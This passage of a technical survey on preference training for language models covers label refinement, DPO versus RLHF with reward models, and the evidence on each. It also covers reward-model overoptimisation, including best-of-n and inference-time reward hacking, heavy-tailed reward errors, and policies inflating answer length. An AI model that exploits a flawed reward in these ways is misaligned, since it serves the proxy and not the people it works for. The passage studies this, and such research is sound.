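The delta learning experiments used weak answers but fairly accurate labels. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) made both the answers and the labels unreliable. A small model wrote the demonstrations, and another version of it chose between the two answers in each pair. A larger model trained on the demonstrations and the choices. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

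The larger model did better on new prompts than the small model whose answers it had copied, so copying alone passed the first yardstick. However, the larger model still learned many of the small model's mistakes. DPO, which should have corrected these mistakes, brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did help when a perfect judge replaced the small model, even though the larger model had started from the same flawed demonstrations.

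Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Correcting many learned mistakes requires moving far from that model, which requires a small β. With an unreliable judge, a small β led to overoptimisation. A large β prevented that but left most of the mistakes uncorrected.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

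1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the set in each round.
5. Train the original base model from scratch on the revised set, and repeat.

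The halves matter because a model tends to reproduce the mistakes in answers it has already trained on. The method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, using the same unreliable judge. It also moved the policy much further from the first SFT model than DPO did. Replacing demonstrations without using the judge made results worse, so even poor comparisons contained useful information.

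A study with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to make each comparison. Each method received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds. DPO improved the model but then stalled or progressed slowly, depending on β, while refinement improved it faster. The results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations and a reliable judge, perhaps because comparing two answers to an everyday request is fairly easy even in a hurry.

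These results are consistent with the cap on copying, because refinement raises the cap by improving the targets every round, much as expert iteration does. But they show that comparisons can be more useful for repairing a dataset than for training a policy directly. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so PPO with a separate reward model might handle the same errors better.

The contrast with delta learning suggests that weak answers are less of a problem than a weak judge. The model's starting ability matters too. The models in the delta learning tests were already competent, and a small change in the right direction was enough, whereas those in the refinement tests had just learned many mistakes.

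### Less varied answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT, reinforcement learning against a reward model, and best-of-16 sampling in 7-billion-parameter models. With GPT-4 as the judge, reinforcement learning beat SFT at summarising and at following instructions, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Best-of-16 beat reinforcement learning at summarising but did worse at following instructions. Preference training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives.

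Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries from the reinforcement learning model were much more alike than those from the SFT model, both in wording and in a measure of similarity in meaning. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after reinforcement learning. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful loss of variety, though the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

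The loss of variety matters for story writing, where users may want several different drafts, and for best-of-n sampling, which gains little from near-identical answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for these uses. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but it lowered the quality of the summaries and made them even less varied.

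## Are a separate reward model and fresh samples needed?

A separate reward model and fresh samples from the policy usually improve on DPO trained on the original comparisons, although in theory they should add nothing. Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations and favour the idea that judging an answer is simpler to learn than writing one.

The reason to expect no gain is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose people's preferences X produce a set of comparisons Y, and training turns Y into a reward model Z. The theorem states that

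I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reward model can lose information about what people prefer, but it can't contain any that the comparisons lack. Fresh samples don't add any either, because the policy writes them and the reward model labels them, so no person makes a new judgement.

Another argument for fresh samples, from robotics, is that a learner acting for itself sees its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies directly to language models, which normally can't delete a token once they have written it.

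### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and training with a separate reward model can produce the same policy. If the reward model can represent the same set of scores as DPO's implicit reward, β log[π/π_ref], both methods minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons, so they find the same scores.

RLHF still has to turn those scores into a policy. Putting the DPO policy's implicit reward into the formula for the best policy, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, gives

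π_ref · (π_DPO / π_ref) = π_DPO

with Z equal to 1. The second stage of RLHF therefore leads back to the DPO policy.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. The reference policy gives them equally often, and people prefer A 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these preferences scores A 1 point higher than B. With β at 1, the best policy for that reward gives A 73% of the time. DPO raises A's probability until A's implicit reward is also 1 point higher than B's, which happens when the probability reaches the same 73%.

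The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they include few of the possible answers. If the data are misleading, both routes reach the same bad policy. But the proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the model can represent the best policy for the learned reward. It seems reasonable to assume that the reward model and the policy can express the same scores, since developers usually build both from the same language model.

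### A test with summaries

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues trained small open language models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 comparisons.

For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The researchers trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss and settings as in the offline runs. They sampled only once, before training began.

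The table gives the share of posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the human one, as Swamy and colleagues report it.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

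When both methods started from the same SFT model and made the same number of updates, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six percentage points at both sizes. Online DPO also improved policies already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements. Longer training explains only part of this improvement, since a second pass of offline DPO gained 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 for the online stage.

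The tests used 600 posts, so chance could shift a single run's result by about two points, and the reported results are averages over three runs. To check that online DPO hadn't just learned to score well with GPT-4o, the researchers also measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Online DPO scored higher on this measure too.

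### Five explanations that fall short

Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves because they show what the policy currently gets wrong. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how this helps when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. That reward model is enough, in principle, to calculate the best policy without sampling. This objection is theoretical, though, and the calculation would take impossibly long for a real language model.

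Another possibility is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Its loss includes only the answers in the dataset, so the policy can drift towards bad answers outside it. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't close the gap completely, and Swamy and colleagues penalised drift in the same way in their offline and online runs.

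Online training might also give the policy an easier problem to solve, even if the extra samples are redundant. In the same way, a Sudoku puzzle gets easier when someone fills in more squares, even if the original numbers already determined them. The researchers tested this by generating and labelling summaries for additional posts, which nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely changed.

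Online DPO might improve on offline DPO because a reward model makes better use of varied data than a policy does. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models, with pairs generated by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, which this explanation doesn't predict.

However, online DPO starting from the SFT model now only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online stage only relabelled the SFT model's own samples, using a reward model instead of GPT-4o. The result still suggests that the six-point lead in the main experiment depended partly on which model had written the training summaries, which gives some support to the idea that a policy learns more from its own samples.

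The remaining possibility is that separate reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared a separate reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a version of the implicit reward that leaves out the reference policy. The separate model was the most accurate on new comparisons similar to the training data, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used each one to pick the best of many new samples. The separate model's advantage is real, but these results don't explain why models with the same starting point and data should differ even on familiar answers.

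### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues keep one explanation, which is that a good answer is harder to produce than to recognise (a gap between generation and verification). For example, a route through a maze can be judged by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

The same difference appears in the mathematics. With β at 1 and no reference policy, the best policy chooses each token a after a partial answer s with a probability proportional to

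sum of exp(r(y)) over every complete answer y that begins with s and then a

A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but the policy's first token depends on the scores of every possible continuation. Even with ten options for each token, a 53-token summary, the longest allowed in these experiments, could continue in 10⁵² ways after its first token.

Turning a policy into a reward only requires taking logarithms, but the reverse requires an enormous sum over all possible responses, which reinforcement learning approximates. The equivalence theorem covers which solutions exist, but not how hard they are to learn. Because DPO expresses its reward through token probabilities, it has to learn the policy, which is harder than learning the reward.

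According to the hypothesis, neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one. Training a reward model therefore finds a fairly simple scoring rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning finds a good policy for that rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't the best policy for any simple rule. Swamy and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that offline training would match RLHF if it were limited to policies that are best for simple rules. The only practical way they know to impose that limit is to train a reward model first.

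This would explain the gain without contradicting the data processing inequality. The reward model adds no information about people's preferences, but it helps training make better use of a limited number of comparisons.

When reward models selected the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size as the policy. A much larger one was not noticeably better. Judging these summaries therefore seems to need less capacity than writing them.

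The hypothesis also predicts that online DPO should lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. In the first of two tests of this prediction, Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Online DPO then improved the offline DPO policy by only about one percentage point.

They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the human one. Judging by this measure is no easier than writing, because a judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve. But the reward model had no access to the human summary of a new post, so it may have been too inaccurate to help, regardless of how hard judging was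 compared with writing.

With unlimited comparisons, the advantage should disappear, because the data would determine the best choice at every step. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, online DPO kept a lead of roughly 10 to 12 points. They conclude that summarisation would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains for the lead to disappear. The tests therefore did not refute the hypothesis, but the lead would also stay constant if something else caused it.

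### Why the implicit reward generalises worse

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate (explicit) reward model. They trained both on three preference datasets, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one.

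On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons. Its lead there averaged about three percentage points and reached seven at most. For example, the implicit reward of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was more accurate than the explicit model on the training dataset (75.3% versus 71.7%) but less accurate on the others (66.3% versus 68.3%).

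Lin and colleagues also tested how much this matters for training. Offline DPO raised a 2-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on fresh samples. The win rate reached 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward labelled the samples, and 13.9% when a separate, explicit reward model did. Most of the extra gain therefore depended on the separate reward model. The later rounds also used new prompts, so the one-point gain without a separate model may not come from fresh samples alone.

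Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the way each kind of reward responds to individual words. A language model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, which tends to reflect meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from this representation, h. If the representations stay fixed during training, one update on a preference pair changes the score of a new answer by

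a positive number × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

The dot product is positive when the new answer's representation is closer in direction to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. A paraphrase of the chosen answer should therefore gain too, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "great" at some point in an answer lowers the probability of other words that could go there, including "excellent", so training can lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward is at most 50% accurate on tokens that did not appear in training. An explicit reward model can do better if the representations capture the relevant meaning.

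They demonstrated this with prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

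The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
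| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They had no advantage when the subject changed, and after training on chat they were about ten points worse at mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal. It may not be a general rule, because Lin and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a small Gemma model on the same chat dataset. The model's explicit reward scored 83.0% on a benchmark's reasoning questions, and its implicit reward scored 71.7%.

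Razin and colleagues also dispute that the gap between generation and verification explains these differences in accuracy. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, while the policy becomes at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as the reference policy to give a correct answer. With δ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, the trained policy could rank answers perfectly and still give a correct one only about once in 6,700 attempts.

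They tested this on a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. Yet the policy used to compute the implicit reward didn't produce a single valid route.

This weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' case, because they had counted the lower accuracy of implicit rewards as a prediction of their hypothesis, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may help explain why policies trained with DPO often perform worse than those trained with RLHF, and suggest that DPO's sensitivity to wording could be another cause.

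### When the best answers are improbable

The equivalence theorem is about the policy that perfect training would eventually reach. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, so how quickly a method moves probability towards good answers also matters. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that this speed depends on how likely the best answers are under the reference policy.

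They tested this with rewards based on an answer's length, so they could measure the true reward exactly. One task rewarded shorter answers, and the best ones were much shorter than the reference policy usually wrote. In another, the best answers were close to the average length in the data, which the reference policy already produced often. A third task also rewarded short answers, but 95% of the answers in its preference data had been cut short, so most of the data differed from the reference policy's own answers.

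Fresh samples helped when short answers were best. PPO learned faster and reached shorter answers when it sampled more often in smaller batches, and the advantage was greater in the third task. When average-length answers were best, how often it sampled made little difference.

The benefit of pushing down bad answers followed the same pattern. DPO clearly beat SFT on the chosen answers in both tasks that rewarded short answers, but the two performed similarly when average-length answers were best. Copying is therefore often enough when the reference policy already gives the best answers regularly.

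Pushing down bad answers speeds up training because it concentrates probability on the most likely answer. Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One large update against the third answer might change these to 71%, 26% and 3%. The first answer gains 11 points, 7 from the third answer and 4 from the second. Tajwar and colleagues call this mode-seeking. SFT instead spreads probability over all the good answers in its data, so it takes longer to concentrate on any of them.

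Mode-seeking is useful if the model's most likely answer is good, but offline training cannot correct a bad one that is missing from the data. Fresh samples can reveal the problem if the reward model gives that answer a low score. This helps explain why mode-seeking and fresh samples worked best together. In the tasks that rewarded short answers, DPO on fresh samples outperformed offline DPO, PPO and SFT on fresh samples.

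The results were similar with more realistic rewards. A large reward model replaced human judges, and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters did better when it trained on fresher samples. DPO also improved on the reference policy more than SFT on the chosen answers did, both for this model and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on a larger dataset. Tajwar and colleagues didn't control how likely the best answers were in these tests, so the length experiments are better evidence of when each method is needed.

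Samples don't have to be completely fresh. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because it leaves out samples that the policy has moved too far from. A method that repeatedly copied the best of n samples improved with two updates per sample, but too many updates made it worse.

### New labels on new samples

Fresh samples can be much more useful if they come with new preference labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of online DPO in which every round collects true preference labels on new samples. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out a gain here, because each round adds information about what people prefer.

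Their theory measures coverage by comparing how much the two policies' answers vary in each relevant quality. Suppose the target policy's answers vary widely in clarity, but the current policy's are nearly all equally clear. Comparing the current policy's answers then gives little information about the value of clarity. The coverage number C, which is higher when coverage is poorer, is the smallest number for which the target policy's variance is at most C times the current policy's for every quality or mixture of qualities.

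Offline training keeps the same C throughout. In online training, the first round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next samples vary in more useful ways and their labels are more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. To learn the target policy's weights to within an error of ε, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

offline: C / ε²

online: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R/ε)

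where R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest problems of this kind, and the online figure is enough for any of them. Suppose C is 1,000 and R is 5. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 requires 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 online. An error of 0.01 requires 10 million offline and 250,000 online.

Online training still needs about C comparisons in its first round, so a poor starting policy still increases the number of comparisons needed. It doesn't need those extra comparisons again for each improvement in accuracy. The proof also assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and that the log-probability ratio between the target and starting policies is a weighted sum of known features.

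Kim and colleagues used a fixed reward model to label the samples. Three rounds of online DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. Offline DPO did slightly better on some other benchmarks, including a test of truthfulness. A smaller model that wrote summaries kept improving for five rounds of online DPO, but got worse after the first pass of offline DPO.

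The offline runs reused the first round's labels, while the online runs received new ones every round, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of fresh samples from the value of more labels. Swamy and colleagues' experiment separates them better because all its labels derived from the same human comparisons.

Kim and colleagues' analysis also suggests a reason for caution about that experiment. If each round penalises drift only from the previous round's policy, then solving K rounds exactly with the same reward gives π_ref · exp(K · r/β)/Z. This is the same as dividing β by K, so the total penalty weakens with each round. When Swamy and colleagues improved an offline DPO policy with online DPO, they measured drift from the offline DPO policy, so some of the improvement may come from this weaker penalty. The weaker penalty can't explain online DPO's six-point lead over offline DPO, because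 they measured drift from the SFT model in both of those runs.

A separate reward model has another advantage in this theory, because it gives the size of the difference between two answers, while a preference label gives only a noisy indication of which is better. With exact differences, the error can fall in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples n grows, compared with 1/√n for preference labels. Four times as many samples would cut the error to a quarter instead of a half. But the error can't fall below that of the reward model, however many samples the policy produces.

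A carefully chosen fixed dataset could replace most of the rounds. Kim and colleagues describe a method that takes half of its samples from the current policy and half from a distribution calculated before training to make the answers vary in every relevant quality. The method needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. But to calculate that distribution, a developer would need to know the relevant qualities in advance and solve a separate problem for every prompt.

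## At what point does the reward model stop being a good guide?

Suppose an answer with x supporting details is worth x − x²/20 points. The first few details help a lot, later ones help less, and any after the tenth make the answer worse because it becomes tedious. The training answers have one to four details each, so the best of them is worth 3.2 points, and so is a perfect copy of it.

A reward model has to estimate the value of longer answers from these four. The best-fitting straight line is 0.25 + 0.75x, where x is the number of details. It ranks all four answers correctly and is off by at most 0.05 points on each. But it keeps rising by 0.75 with every extra detail, so a policy trained against it keeps adding details.

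| Details | Fitted score | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| 7 | 5.50 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 10.00 | 4.55 |
| 16 | 12.25 | 3.20 |
| 20 | 15.25 | 0.00 |

The policy beats copying as long as its answers have more than 4 and fewer than 16 details. The true reward peaks at 10 details, where an answer is worth 5 points. Overoptimisation begins there, but an answer with 13 details is still worth 4.55 points, compared with 3.2 for the copy's answer. A developer needs to know the peak to decide when to stop training, and the break-even point at 16 details to choose between copying and preference optimisation.

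The fitted score can differ widely from the true worth before the policy has passed either point. At 10 details, the line overestimates the answer's worth by 2.75 points, yet no better answer exists.

More comparisons might have revealed the bend in the curve. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with two details beats one with a single detail 70% of the time, and an answer with four beats one with three 66% of the time. That difference exceeds two standard errors only after about 900 comparisons of each pair. Even then, the reward model would have to extrapolate the curve past four details.

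### Noise that only shrinks the gain

The line's errors depend on the number of details, so they all point the same way once answers get long. Random errors do less damage. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an answer scoring s points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward above average of

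s · V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really worth about 2 points more than average. The other half of its lead is luck. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

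Selection still helps in this setting, but it takes more samples. If the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 answers gains 2.5 points on the proxy and 1.25 in true reward. A perfect judge would gain 1.77 from the same 16 samples, and the noisy judge needs about 100 samples to match that.

The KL-penalised objective follows the same pattern. Its ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). If r is quality plus independent noise, this factor splits into one part for quality and another for noise, so quality improves as much as it would with a perfect reward, and the noise only adds to the KL divergence. If β is 0.5 and quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the policy gains 2 points of quality but moves 4 nats from the starting model, compared with 2 nats under a perfect reward.

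Since the true reward never falls under this kind of noise, a curve that rises and then falls must have another cause.

### Rare, extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors in a reward model can make a KL penalty ineffective. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, which makes very large values much more common than in a normal distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

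Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds x points is 1/x³. A policy that gave answers with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time would raise its average proxy reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting model. If it instead gave answers with errors above 100,000 points 0.01% of the time, the average proxy reward would rise by the same amount, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0024 nats. By choosing rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could add at most 0.55 points.

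Such a policy is hardly better than the starting model. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change average quality only slightly, so nearly all of the extra proxy reward is error. Choosing only answers that score above a high threshold has the same result. When errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the answers above the threshold are on average no better than ordinary ones.

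The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to raise both reward and KL divergence, and possibly quality too. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once the policy reaches that limit, making rare errors more extreme can raise the average score using less KL divergence than improving ordinary answers would.

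They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using that sequence for 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. The search covered a tiny share of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors.

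Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can then rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They also describe a case where errors that depend on quality prevent this, even though the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes no errors on answers more than one standard deviation from average. On answers closer to average, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre answers when they have large positive errors, so selecting harder for a high score can't push quality more than about one standard deviation above average.

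### Errors that reverse the gain

When a reward model's errors systematically favour one kind of answer, strong optimisation can make that kind dominate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers. Two have starting probabilities of 49% each and true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a starting probability of 2% and a true value of 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to a misleading feature that only the third answer has, so the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

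The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks useful on ordinary samples. The starting policy's average true value is 0.74. With β at 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the average to 0.82, mostly by replacing the middling answer with the good one. The average falls to 0.78 with β at 0.05, and to 0.47 with β at 0.02, where the policy gives the worst answer 86% of the time.

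Gao and colleagues give answer length as a more familiar example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though this stops being true beyond some length. They mention that this had been a real problem in their other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

A reward model can also go wrong by rewarding length when length itself never improves an answer. Longer answers might tend to be better only because they contain more information. Training would then make answers longer without adding information, and quality would stay the same instead of falling.

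Optimisation doesn't always lead to a decline in the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues identify four possibilities for best-of-n as n grows: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their abstract, which is too strong given the other three cases.

Their theorem also states that the curve changes direction at most once for any true reward, which is false in general. It holds if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose answers are good only if they rank between the 85th and 95th percentiles on the proxy or in the top 0.1%. The chance of getting a good answer is 10% with a single sample, 41% with the best of 10, 10% with the best of 100 and 63% with the best of 1,000, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the later improvement.

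### Measuring the peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in language models, using models from the GPT-3 family. A gold model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred, and the researchers kept 10,000 pairs for testing. In most experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

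A simple formula described the gold score well for each of the two optimisation methods. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and two constants, a and b, which depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the position and height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
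| Slope | a − 2b·d | a − b − b·log d |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Value of d where the gain is back to zero | a/b | exp(a/b) |

The example with supporting details follows the best-of-n formula, with a = 1, b = 1/20 and the number of details in place of d. In both formulas, the policy stays better than the starting model long after the peak. With best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL divergence.

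Suppose, for illustration, that the constants for best-of-n are a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true reward then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to the best of about 148 samples. A perfect copy of best-of-4 has a d of 0.8, which is 1.2 below the peak. Because the curve is symmetrical, best-of-n past the peak has a lower true reward than the copy only when d exceeds 3.2, which takes about 77,000 samples.

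The constants differ for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and returns to zero at 148 nats. The two formulas are easy to confuse, and using the best-of-n formula with these constants would put the peak at 1.6 nats. One figure caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues mistakenly calls a/(2b) the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.

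Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails for very small changes to the policy. They based both formulas on experimental results, not on a theory of how reward models fail.

### What moves the peak

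Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed about the same for every reward model size, while b fell as size increased. The peak depends on exp(a/b), so a small change in b can shift it a lot. When a is 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on new pairs. Showing a model the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, reducing its loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while a model trained once on 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Above the threshold, true reward rose with the amount of data, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find as clean a formula for this as for model size.

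In a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy did not seem to find the reward model's errors sooner, although one might expect it to, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. It gained less than the smaller policy because it started from a higher score.

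Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores instead, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores for individual prompts can vary erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy model was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge to the pothole answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Because the experiment treats gold scores as the truth, it can't measure how far they are from what people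 want.

Gao and colleagues suggest that random noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, while b mostly reflects systematic errors on answers unlike those in the training data. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors related to quality explain the decline, since the reward models they tested had light tails. They acknowledge that heavy-tailed errors in the older models could be another explanation.

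### The same curve in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two methods that apply different losses to the same difference in implicit rewards. IPO (identity preference optimisation) aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops widening the margin once it is large enough. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of β and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human one.

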